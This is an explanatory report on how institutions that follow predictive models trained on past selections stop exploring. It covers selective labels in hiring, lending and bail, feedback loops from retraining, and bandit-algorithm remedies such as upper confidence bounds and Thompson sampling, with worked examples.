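# Loss of exploration when institutions defer to models trained on past successes

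## Selection decisions, predictive models and exploration

Employers, film studios, research funders, venture capital firms and drug companies must choose a few candidates from many, and more and more of them use software that predicts which will succeed. The software learns from whom the institution hired or what it funded in the past, and which of those did well, so it tends to give high scores to candidates that resemble earlier winners. An institution that follows the scores learns a lot about the kinds of candidate it already backs and almost nothing about the kinds it turns away. Researchers call this a loss of exploration, and it can let a mistaken low opinion of something unfamiliar last indefinitely.

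An institution may learn very little about the applicants it rejects. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Between January 2016 and April 2019, the company received 88,666 applications, around 200 for each opening. Recruiters who never met the applicants rejected 95% of them based on résumé information in an online portal, and the company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed. So out of 200 applicants, roughly ten got an interview and one got a job. The company found out how those ten did but learned nothing about the other 190, so it could not tell whether the best analyst of the year was among them.

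Choosing the ten is a *selection decision*, a choice of which few candidates get a scarce opportunity. The candidates can be people, scripts, grant proposals, start-ups or drug targets (molecules in the body that a drug acts on). A *predictive model* is a program fitted to past cases that estimates a new candidate's chance of success. "Success" has to be a recorded outcome, and the one a model learns to predict is called its *label*. Labels are often a poor stand-in for what the institution wants. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small number of hires, so their models predicted whether the company would hire an applicant it had interviewed. That outcome depends on the company's approval and the applicant's willingness to accept, as well as on talent.

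*Deference* means following a model's ranking without using independent judgement to depart from it. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence. *Exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn from the outcome. For example, a company explores when it interviews someone from a college it has never hired from, partly to see how its graduates do. As far as Li and colleagues could tell, most hiring models on the market only exploit, though vendors publish little about how their products work.

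### The loop

The process runs in a circle, and something different can go wrong at each step.

1. *Past choices create records.* The files hold outcomes for the selected candidates and blanks for everyone else, a situation known as selective labels. They also preserve the tastes of whoever did the selecting. A grant funder's label may be nothing more than an earlier panel's verdict, and drug data pile up around the targets that laboratories have already studied heavily.

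2. *Engineers fit a model to the records.* Where the records are thick, the estimates can be good. Where they are thin the model still produces a number, but it is mostly an extrapolation from other sorts of candidate.

3. *The model ranks new candidates.* The usual design ranks them by predicted success alone, and taking the top of such a list every time, with no allowance for learning, is greedy selection. Two applicants with equal scores rank equally even if one score rests on thousands of similar cases and the other on three. Mathematicians study the consequences as bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them.

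4. *The institution follows the ranking.* This is where deference comes in, and nobody has to decide on it. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, report on a firm whose partners give direct attention to only the top five to seven percent of founding teams. The partners make the final choice, but only from the queue that reaches them. If other institutions use the same model, a candidate rejected in one place meets the same score in the next.

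5. *The new outcomes become the next training data.* Several of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use the performance of companies they have backed to refine the models that score the next ones. Those companies have also had the money, advice and attention that come with being chosen, so selection may have helped to cause the success that the model now learns from. In hiring, according to Liu, Eaton and colleagues, in *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, the decision to accept or reject itself goes back to the model as feedback. A rejection can then count as evidence against similar people although nobody tested the person rejected.

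Retraining a model on the outcomes of the applicants it selected corrects overestimates, but not underestimates that keep applicants from being selected. If a model overrates applicants with a certain degree, they get interviews and do badly, and the next version scores them lower. But if it underrates applicants who taught themselves to program and none of them gets an interview, there are no outcomes to correct their low score. Frequent retraining doesn't fix this by itself. Li and colleagues updated their conventional model throughout with the available outcomes of the applicants it selected, but they still describe it as myopic because its selections didn't take the value of learning into account.

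### How common such models are

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many institutions run this loop, because they usually measure the use of "AI", which covers chatbots that draft job adverts as well as models that rank applicants. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of their organisations used AI for recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it in HR. SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses.

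MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American HR employees in March 2026, reports a much higher figure, with 73% of employers using AI in hiring decisions. Three months of growth can't plausibly explain the gap, but the samples and questions also differ. SHRM's figure is probably the better guide to the ordinary employer. It also fits better with *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), which found that use among New Jersey employers "remains modest" at every stage of hiring. Ranking may be rarer still. In the same team's 2023 survey, 46% of the organisations that had at least one AI hiring tool never used such tools to score or rank applicants, and 18% did so often or always. However, large employers use AI more and presumably receive more applications, so the share of applicants scored by a model could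 be well above the share of employers that have one.

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, seem to be adopting AI quickly. PitchBook (2025) polled 116 investors at a technology conference in Lisbon, and 26% named identifying relevant deals as a top use of AI. Affinity's *2026 Private Capital Predictions*, a survey of 275 private equity and venture investors, reports a rise from 13% to 28% in the use of AI for investment decisions, though Affinity sells software to such investors, so its figures call for some caution. In 30 interviews in 2025, Hellmann and colleagues found that most of the data-driven firms score and rank start-ups and set thresholds that determine which ones a human reviews. The researchers deliberately sought out heavy users, and even at these firms humans almost always made the final decision.

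Research funders are far more reluctant to use AI. DORA, which campaigns for reform in how institutions assess research, based *Navigating AI in Funding* (2026) on meetings attended by over 40 representatives. Most funders there prohibit AI in the scientific sifting of proposals, though some use it to match proposals with assessors. Drug companies are much more willing to use AI. In Benchling's *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026), 58% of the organisations surveyed were adopting it to identify targets. However, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Enablement in Biotech*, the sample was roughly 100 organisations that already used AI in research and development, so the share across the whole industry could be a good deal lower.

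### March on exploration and exploitation

Organisations explored too little long before they used predictive models. The standard account is *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, by the organisation theorist James March (1991), which applied earlier work in economics and on adaptive systems to how organisations learn. For March, exploration covers search, risk taking, experimentation and play, and exploitation covers refinement, efficiency and execution. These senses are broader than the ones that apply to a single selection decision, but the conflict is the same because both activities draw on the same limited resources. An organisation that only explores runs many experiments without getting good at anything, while one that only exploits can settle into a stable but second-rate practice.

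March thought organisations nearly always drift towards exploitation because of the feedback they receive. The returns to exploration are less certain, come later and tend to land further from the people who took the risk. A recruiter who interviews an unusual applicant gives up an hour this week, and the applicant may well fail. Any benefit is a better idea of whom to interview next year, and it may go to a different recruiter. A familiar applicant brings benefits sooner and more reliably. Competence strengthens the effect because an organisation gets better at what it does, which raises the reward for doing it again, until skill at an inferior activity can crowd out a better one it has barely tried.

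The paper also includes a small simulation that bears on deference. Reality consists of 30 facts, each +1 or −1. Fifty people hold beliefs about them, some right, some wrong and some blank, and the organisation has an official "code" of beliefs that starts out empty. In every period, people adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code moves towards the beliefs of people who are more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right. March found that the final shared beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, and most accurate when the code also updated quickly. This is because the code can improve only by drawing on beliefs that differ from its own, and fast adoption removes those differences too soon.

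Up to a point, the code in March's simulation resembles a predictive model, and the speed at which people adopt it resembles deference. Staff who quickly adopt a model's predictions can no longer show where it is wrong. But nobody in the simulation observes reality. Knowledge comes only from sorting through the beliefs that people began with, so the simulation has no counterpart to the missing outcomes of rejected candidates.

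### Three different complaints

Critics of predictive selection often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One criticism of predictive models is that they repeat past bias. The usual example is Amazon's résumé screener, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". This criticism concerns the contents of the records, and an institution could in principle address it with better records or a better label.

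Another criticism is that models stop the institution learning. This is the most important criticism here, and it can hold even where nobody was ever prejudiced. Suppose a company once interviewed four self-taught programmers and all four had a bad day. The record is accurate and the low score is a fair reading of it, but the score does harm when it prevents a fifth interview. Lost learning is also a large part of why bias lasts, since an institution that started with a badly biased model could recover fairly fast if it kept trying some of the people the model ranked low.

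The remaining claim is that models narrow what a whole field tries. One studio's blind spot does little harm to cinema if other studios have different ones, so this claim depends on how many institutions share a model or its errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the popular objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work, arguing that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one whatever the algorithm. They take the failure to explore much more seriously and call it "perhaps the most compelling" objection.

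### Compared with whom?

None of this counts against predictive models unless they explore less than the people they replace, and human selectors also favor past winners. In the PitchBook survey, 30% of investors ranked the executive team's experience and pedigree as their top criterion, and 48% called an inexperienced or unbalanced founding team a red flag. Li and colleagues cite an ethnography in which a recruiter at an elite firm says of one applicant, "Anyone who plays squash I love", and another study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. At the Fortune 500 company, even the model that did not explore picked applicants with better estimated odds of being hired than those the recruiters chose.

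Replacing human judgment with a model may or may not reduce exploration. People explore by accident when they disagree, act on hunches, or meet candidates at career fairs whom no search would have found. Hedden and Raghavan point to mathematical results in which small amounts of randomness or variety among the choosers are enough to produce exploration "for free". A consistent model removes some of that noise, along with the accidental learning it produces. But if a firm's recruiters all have similar tastes, such as a love of squash, there is little variety to lose.

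Models can also help people find candidates they would never have seen otherwise. Venture capitalists have traditionally found companies through their own networks, but one firm interviewed by Hellmann and colleagues runs about a thousand start-up leads a week through its system. Some firms knowingly let more weak candidates through to avoid filtering out atypical founders. Others told the researchers that models trained on past deals may favour founders like those already backed.

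A model might choose a more varied group than the recruiters did and still choose only people it can already score with confidence. The institution would then learn little about the doubtful cases, so a wider search is not quite the same as exploration. Researchers therefore need to measure both how varied the selected candidates are and how often the institution gets an outcome for a kind of candidate it was unsure about. They can usually measure variety from the applications alone, but they need outcomes for the rejected candidates to show that the institution was wrong about them, and ordinary records don't contain those outcomes.

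## Outcomes are seen only for what was chosen

Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them on bail. Each decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, so bail seems a good test of whether a model can predict better than a person. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with the judges, but outcomes were available only for the defendants whom judges had released. The same five researchers had named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

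Courts can observe whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the defendant was released. If a model trained on released defendants recommends releasing someone of a kind that judges nearly always jail, court records can't show whether the recommendation was right.

The released defendants may also differ from the jailed ones in ways their files don't show. Suppose judges release repeat offenders only when an employer vouches for them in court, and nobody writes that down. The repeat offenders in the data then do well, and the model rates repeat offenders in general as safe.

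The 2017 paper gets around this with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released, has the model select some of them to jail until the release rate matches that of stricter judges, and compares the results with those of the stricter judges. This works because the model only removes people from a group whose outcomes the court already knows. For the same reason, the method can't test a model's decision to release someone whom no judge would release.

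In medicine, this problem has been known for much longer as verification bias, which researchers had described by 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they send for the definitive test, which distorts estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy. An untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, whereas in other fields the missing outcome never comes into existence. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes these two situations. Most selection decisions in film, grants and venture capital are of the second kind, since a script that nobody films has no box office revenue.

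### An error that never shows

Suppose a research funder backs the proposals with a predicted chance of success above 15%. Unusual proposals would succeed 25% of the time if funded, but the model's estimate is 10%, so the funder backs none of them.

Bad luck alone could produce the low estimate. Even if the true success rate were 25%, a funder that backed ten unusual proposals would have about a 24% chance of seeing one success or none.

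Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive each year, 100 of them unusual. The funder backs 300 conventional ones with an average predicted chance of success of 30%, and about 90 succeed, so the predictions closely match the results. About 25 of the 100 unusual proposals would also have succeeded if funded, a higher rate than that of the weakest conventional projects the funder backed. The same thing happens the next year, and the predictions again match the results.

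The opposite error would lead to only one round of poor grants. If the model estimated that unusual proposals succeed 25% of the time and the true rate was 10%, the funder would back all 100 and get about ten successes instead of the expected 25. After retraining on those results, the model would score unusual proposals below the bar.

Lenders know that testing a credit model only on previously accepted clients overstates how well it will do on everyone who applies, because those clients are the ones an earlier model rated least risky. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a rare set of real loans that a lender had approved at random to test credit models on the full range of applicants, and found that tests on accepted clients gave misleading results. Fairness checks have the same gap, since a lender that compares repayment between two groups of accepted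 borrowers learns nothing about a disparity among the people it turned down.

### The hot stove effect

People learn in the same lopsided way, which is called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's observation, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. A diner who gets a bad meal on a restaurant's one off night stays away and never finds out that the meal was unusual, while one who gets a good meal by luck goes back and soon finds out that the food is usually worse.

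Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options. An organisation can therefore look timid or hostile to change even if nobody in it is. Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or more forgetful, which matches March's earlier simulation of slow and fast learners. However, slow learners also take longer to abandon options that really are bad.

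The bias can arise even when an institution sometimes chooses the option it disfavors. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires a few from university B when too few A graduates accept its offers. In a numerical version, each learner tries an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Each learner then averages all the samples they took. These averages have a mean of −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59% of them are negative.

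The bias arises because a bad first impression keeps more weight than a good one. Someone whose first two samples average +1 takes ten more, which bring the expected average down to 1/6. Someone who starts at −1 takes only one more, so their expected average is still −2/3. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable, which is a problem for any field that depends on rare successes.

Careful reasoning helps only in part. Denrell shows that learners who follow the rules of probability exactly, and allow for small samples, estimate the option's value correctly on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs follow a normal distribution, most of these learners still underestimate it slightly, and a minority with high estimates offsets their errors. In Denrell's setting the bias also fades over time, because even disappointed learners keep taking a few samples. The funder with a 15% bar takes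 none, so no new results correct its error.

### Retraining on accepted cases

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that collecting more data isn't enough to solve this problem if the data come from decisions made with a fixed cut-off. In the paper's setting, a repaid loan brings the lender a gain, a default brings a loss, and a refusal counts as zero. Suppose the lender has always refused a group whose members would be profitable, and now uses its records to compare two new rules that differ only in whether they lend to this group. The records contain nobody from the group, and ten times as many loans under the old cut-off wouldn't change that, so the two rules appear equally profitable.

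In the thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus found that decisions based on data from an initial cut-off of 650 or higher were essentially useless, however much data the lender had collected. Kilbertus also proved that a series of retrained cut-off rules can fail to reach the best rule, even when that rule is among those the lender could have chosen.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a stark example. The paper studies performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts, but in this example the population stays the same. Every applicant would succeed if accepted. Nine in ten are of a common kind, and the rest are of a rare kind. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. It predicts a chance of success of 1/(1 + e^−θ) for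 the rare kind and 1/(1 + e^θ) for the common kind, so the two predictions always add up to 100%. The institution accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%.

If the institution could see every outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0. The model would then predict 50% for everyone, and the institution would admit them all. That prediction is too low for both kinds, but raising it for the rare kind would lower it for the common kind, which is nine times as numerous.

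If θ starts even slightly above zero, the model gives the common kind less than a 50% chance of success, and the institution rejects all of them. Its records then hold only the rare kind, who all succeed, and the best fit to those records is the largest θ allowed. If the maximum is 5, one round of retraining produces a model that gives the rare kind a 99.3% chance and the common kind 0.7%. Further rounds don't change it. The model is then as far from the right answer as it can get, though it predicts the cases in the institution's records almost perfectly.

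This counterexample was constructed to make retraining fail. A model with one more adjustable number could raise one kind without lowering the other. The result shows that nothing in the procedure prevents retraining from going this badly wrong, but not how often it does. Retraining every night instead of every year would only lead the institution to the wrong answer sooner.

### Planning for the worst case

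Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a fix that keeps rejected applicants in the training data. The institution has their application forms but doesn't know how they would have done, so the method gives each of them a range of possible success rates, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. Accepted applicants keep their real outcomes. The method then looks for the model that performs best if each rejected applicant's true rate lies at whichever end of the range makes the model perform worse.

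Let Δ be the model's loss (its penalty for a poor prediction) if the applicant would succeed minus its loss if they would fail. The penalty for a rejected applicant is the loss in the case of failure plus log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)), which is a smooth stand-in for the larger of *l*Δ and *u*Δ. A very low score for someone who might well have succeeded now carries a heavy penalty, so the model can no longer give very low scores to a whole kind of applicant without being penalized.

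Applied to the counterexample, this formula corrects most of the model's error but not the institution's decision. Suppose the institution knows nothing about the common kind, so their range runs from 0 to 1. Then θ settles at about 0.105 instead of the maximum, and the predictions are 53% for the rare kind and 47% for the common kind. These are very close to the best model available, but the bar is 50%, so the institution still rejects nine applicants in ten, all of whom would have succeeded. The small remaining error comes from the smoothing, and a slightly different formula would remove it. Still, a nearly correct model can keep leading to the wrong decision, and the method doesn't itself give anyone a trial.

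In general, the repaired model is guaranteed to stay within a certain distance of the model that retraining would settle on if every outcome were visible. That distance grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of their ranges. The guarantee holds only if the population doesn't react too strongly to the model and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. For an employer that rejects 95% of applicants on their résumés, the guarantee would be weak unless the ranges were narrow.

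The researchers narrow these ranges by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance of repayment can change by at most two percentage points for each point of credit score, and applicants with a score of 60 repay 70% of the time. Then those with a score of 50 must repay between 50% and 90% of the time. At a score of 20, the range is 0 to 100%. An institution using this method therefore learns most about applicants it narrowly rejected and least about those unlike anyone it has accepted, who matter most for exploration.

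The researchers note that an institution can't use accepted cases to work out the limit on how fast chances of success can change, because two patterns of success can match for every accepted applicant and still differ for the rejected ones. The limit has to come from expert knowledge or from accepting some people at random, which is itself a form of exploration.

The experiments used American credit-score data to simulate a lender with 100,000 applicants per round, over 400 rounds of retraining. The lender approved anyone its model gave at least a 50% chance of repaying, and the model was penalized for scoring Black and white applicants differently on average. After each round, applicants' credit scores rose if they were more likely than not to repay and fell otherwise. These changes were larger for applicants the model had rated highly.

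The repaired method came closest to a lender that could see every outcome. A lender that trained only on accepted applicants was further away, and pooling the accepted applicants from the last three rounds made almost no difference, which is fairly direct evidence that a longer history doesn't help. A standard statistical correction did worst and never stabilized. Corrections of that type give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones. They need every case to have had some chance of selection, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, but a strict cut-off leaves many cases with no chance.

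The method also worked reasonably well with a wrong assumption. The true limit on how fast repayment chances could change was 0.15. The researchers estimated it at 0.287, almost double, from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants. Using this estimate left the repaired model further from the target (a distance of 0.363 instead of 0.212) but raised its prediction loss by only 0.001.

These results are encouraging for lending, but they are weaker evidence about unusual candidates. By the end of the simulation, the average range for rejected applicants was about 16% to 24%, far below the 50% cut-off, so the lender was mostly right to refuse them. The applicants also differed only in credit score and race. Résumés and film scripts differ in hundreds of ways, so few rejected ones will closely resemble an accepted one. Another method fills in the missing outcomes with the model's own guesses and refines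 them. In some tests, it also matched the performance of the lender that saw every outcome, even though its model was further from the target.

### When the missing outcomes do no harm

Some errors about rejected candidates don't change the decision. If unusual proposals succeed 10% of the time and the model's estimate is 5%, a funder that requires at least a 15% chance of success would reject them even with the correct estimate.

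A model trained only on people who were accepted can also be right about those who were rejected. Suppose a company hires purely on a test score, and the chance of doing well in the job rises with the score along the same curve above and below the pass mark. A model fitted to the people who passed will give good estimates for those who failed, provided its form can follow that curve. Kozodoi and colleagues give the general condition for credit, which is that acceptance depended only on recorded attributes and not on anything else connected with repayment. Common models such as logistic regression then need no correction. The form of the model still matters, however. In Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample, acceptance depended only on a recorded attribute, but retraining failed because the model couldn't give both kinds of applicant a high score.

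The condition often fails in practice. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who overrule a favourable score because of a court judgment that isn't in the model's data, and attributes that an old model used but privacy rules later prohibited. An institution can't easily tell whether it has this problem, because its records lack the information that would reveal it.

If a lender always follows the same model, the recorded attributes fully explain every rejection, which satisfies the statistical condition. But the lender then has no outcomes for applicants below the cut-off, so everything it believes about them depends on the curve continuing as expected. Staff who sometimes overrule the model make the records harder to interpret, yet the loans they approve below the cut-off are the only cases that could show the curve is wrong.

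Testing needs correction even when training does not. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that accepted applicants are still an unrepresentative sample, so performance measured on them is too high. New AI systems face this problem as much as the bail algorithms did. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve on.

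## Why always taking the top prediction can settle on the wrong choice

A company that has stopped interviewing self-taught programmers loses out whenever one of them would have been better than the person it hired. How much this matters depends on how likely the company is to get stuck on the wrong choice and how fast the losses add up. Mathematicians can calculate both in a simplified setting called the multi-armed bandit problem, which they have studied since the 1930s. The problem is named after slot machines, once called "one-armed bandits", because the selector is like a gambler choosing among several machines with unknown payouts.

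### The bandit problem and regret

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the basic version of the problem. A selector makes T decisions among K options, called arms. At each decision t, the selector picks one arm, a_t, and sees a reward between 0 and 1 from that arm alone. Each arm has a fixed average reward, μ(a), which the selector doesn't know. In a selection decision, an arm can stand for a kind of candidate, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so μ(a) is the true success rate of that kind.

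Regret measures how much a selection rule loses compared with always choosing the best arm:

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the success rate of the best arm. If the best kind of candidate succeeds 40% of the time and another kind 30%, each choice of the worse kind adds 0.1 to regret. A selector who makes that choice 1,000 times gets about 100 fewer successes.

Any rule that starts without information about which arm is better will have some regret, because it has to try the worse arm to find out that it is worse. A good rule chooses the worse arm less and less often, so its average regret per decision, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero. A bad rule has linear regret, meaning that its total regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average does not shrink towards zero.

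### Five trials of something new

Suppose an employer knows from thousands of past hires that a familiar kind of applicant succeeds 30% of the time. A new kind would succeed 40% of the time, but the employer has hired only five of them. Under greedy selection, the employer compares the familiar 30% with the success rate among those five and hires the kind with the higher rate.

The chance that the five hires include at most one success is

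0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.078 + 0.259 ≈ 0.34

In that case the estimate for the new kind is 20% or less, so the employer picks the familiar kind. Without new results to correct that estimate, the employer never tries the new kind again. The familiar kind's estimate already rests on thousands of cases, so it won't fall far enough to change this.

The risk of a lasting error is higher than 34%, because the employer can also get stuck later. If two of the first five hires succeed, the estimate is 40%, which matches the true rate, so the employer keeps hiring the new kind. But if the next two hires fail, the record falls to two in seven, or 29%, and the employer gives up on the new kind for good. The same happens after any later run of bad luck that takes the average below 30%. The total risk that greedy selection settles on the worse option is about 58% in this example, if the employer stays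 with the new kind in a tie.

An employer who is stuck loses an average of 0.1 successes per decision from then on. Even if we count only those who get stuck after the first five trials, expected regret over T decisions is at least 0.34 × 0.1 × T, or 0.034T. This is at least 34 missed successes in 1,000 decisions and 340 in 10,000.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this failure is general. Suppose the selector starts with N trials of each of two arms, and neither arm's success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the gap between the arms is small compared with 1/√N, the chance that greedy selection never picks the better arm again is at least a constant times 1/√N. Quadrupling the starting data therefore only halves this minimum risk. The risk falls quickly once N is much larger than 1/gap², which is 100 for a ten-point gap. Greedy selection is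 therefore fairly safe for comparing kinds of candidate that an institution already knows well, but dangerous when it has barely tried some of them.

A selector can also get stuck without any bad luck. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates three arms with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, each with a starting estimate of 50%. If greedy selection happens to try the 70% arm first and gets two successes, it stays with that arm. The arm's estimate then settles near 70%, above the 50% still assumed for the other two, so greedy selection keeps choosing the worst of the three. A film studio with a fairly profitable formula could be in the same position if it assumes that untried kinds of film are mediocre.

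### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

One standard cure is the upper confidence bound rule, which ranks arms by how good they could plausibly be. It works as follows:

1. For each arm, calculate the average reward so far.
2. Add an exploration bonus that shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows. In Slivkins's textbook it is √(2 log T / n).
3. Choose the arm with the highest total, record the result and repeat.

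An arm can rank first because it has done well or because the selector has little data on it and adds a bonus for that uncertainty. In the second case, each trial reduces the bonus, so an arm that keeps failing soon loses its advantage. Li and colleagues built their exploring résumé screener on this rule.

In the example, suppose the new kind has one success in five, and the bonus is one standard error, a common measure of how uncertain an average is. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 5), or about 0.18. Adding this to the new kind's success rate of 0.20 gives 0.38, which is higher than the familiar kind's 0.30, so the employer tries the new kind again.

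However, a bonus of one standard error isn't enough to prevent a lasting mistake. After two more failures, the record is one success in seven hires, the estimated success rate plus the bonus drops to about 0.275, and the employer stops hiring the new kind of candidate. If all five original hires had failed, this formula would have given a standard error of zero and therefore no bonus.

A larger fixed multiple would only make the mistake rarer. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that regret stays linear if the bonus is any fixed number divided by √n, and that the bonus has to grow with the logarithm of the number of decisions. Over a longer run of decisions, bad luck is more likely to eliminate the better arm, and each such error causes a larger loss. The researchers also studied selectors who mark down uncertain arms. However heavily these selectors did so, their risk of lasting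 failure was similar to that of plain greedy selection.

### Thompson sampling

The other standard solution, Thompson sampling, is older. According to Russo and colleagues, its inventor proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, and researchers largely ignored it until recently. It uses chance, rather than an added bonus, to give uncertain arms a turn.

The selector keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible success rates. In the version described in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), every rate from 0 to 100% starts equally likely, a distribution called Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. At every decision, the selector draws one rate at random from each arm's distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw.

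After one success and four failures, the belief about the new kind is Beta(2, 5). About 42% of draws from this distribution are above 0.30, so the employer has a 42% chance of picking the new kind next. If the next fifteen trials also failed, leaving one success in twenty, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. The table compares the rules for every possible result of the first five trials. The familiar kind's rate is 30% throughout, so greedy selection picks the new kind only if its estimate is above 30%.

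| Successes in five trials | Chance of this result | Estimate for the new kind | Estimate plus one standard error | Chance that Thompson sampling picks the new kind next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 | 26% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 62% | 74% |
| 3 | 23% | 60% | 82% | 93% |
| 4 | 8% | 80% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 100% | over 99% |

Thompson sampling also explores more efficiently than choosing at random. Russo and colleagues give an example in which a selector has tried two arms 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third might be better. Greedy selection would probably choose the first arm forever. A selector who sometimes picks an arm at random would test the second and third equally often, though testing the second is nearly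 useless. Thompson sampling picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best given the evidence so far, which is about 82% of the time for the first, 18% for the third and practically never for the second.

### How fast regret grows

For two arms whose success rates differ by Δ, the standard upper confidence bound algorithm and Thompson sampling both keep expected regret below a constant times

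min(1/Δ, √T) × log T

If the gap is fixed, regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of T. Going from 1,000 decisions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies linear regret by 1,000. The √T part covers gaps so small that the selector can hardly detect them, where each wrong choice also adds very little regret. Apart from constants and logarithms, no rule can do much better.

A selector who always makes 5% of decisions at random will eventually find the better arm but will keep choosing the worse one some of the time, so regret still grows linearly. Slivkins shows that gradually reducing the random share lowers regret to roughly T^(2/3). This is sublinear, but still higher than the √T regret possible when exploration uses what the selector has already learned.

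These guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that every arm's success rate stays the same, each trial is independent of the others, and the selector sees each result before making the next decision. The guarantees also describe how regret grows over a long run, and the constants they omit can matter a lot over a short one.

### When greedy selection explores by accident

Exploration can be hard to defend when it is done on people. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, point out that exploring can mean giving a patient a drug that doctors think is inferior, or releasing a prisoner they think is dangerous, to benefit people in the future. It would therefore be very useful to know when greedy selection learns well enough without exploration.

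The employer in the example knew only the applicants' kind. Real applicants differ in many other ways, which can produce exploration by accident. Suppose a model underrates self-taught programmers, but one has such good test scores that the model ranks that applicant first anyway. The employer hires the applicant, who does well, and the updated model rates the next self-taught applicant higher than it would have before.

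Kannan and colleagues prove that random variation in candidates' features can be enough for greedy selection to perform well. In each round, a selector chooses one of several candidates, each described by d numerical features. A candidate's expected payoff is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the selector must learn. An opponent may choose the features as unhelpfully as possible, but a little random variation, of size σ, is then added to each one. If the same weights apply to all candidates, greedy selection needs no starting data, and its regret (the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best candidate) grows to at most about √(Td)/σ² over T rounds. Halving σ quadruples this limit.

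The result changes if each kind of candidate has its own weights. Greedy selection then needs some starting data about every kind, and without enough of it, regret in some cases grows linearly with constant probability. A shared model can learn about self-taught programmers from graduates' test scores, but a separate model for self-taught programmers learns nothing until the employer hires one of them. Building a separate model for an unfamiliar group may therefore make the problem worse.

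Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied a different setting, in which a doctor, for example, chooses one of two treatments for each new patient. They found that if patients are diverse enough, the regret of greedy selection, meaning the total benefit lost compared with always choosing the better treatment, grows only with log T, where T is the number of patients. This is the best rate possible. Patients are diverse enough if, for any list of weights u, those whose list of features X satisfies X·u ≥ 0 still vary in every direction. Then, whatever the doctor believes about the two treatments, each will look better for some patients, and those patients will be varied enough to correct the doctor's errors.

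The researchers acknowledge that this condition rules out something very common. The payoff formula can't include an intercept, a constant that makes one option better or worse for everybody. The belief that "this kind of applicant generally does worse" is a belief about such a constant. If the constant is low enough, the option looks worse in every case, and greedy selection never tries it. Without the condition, greedy selection may still succeed, and is more likely to when outcomes are less noisy, there are fewer options and the selector starts with more data.

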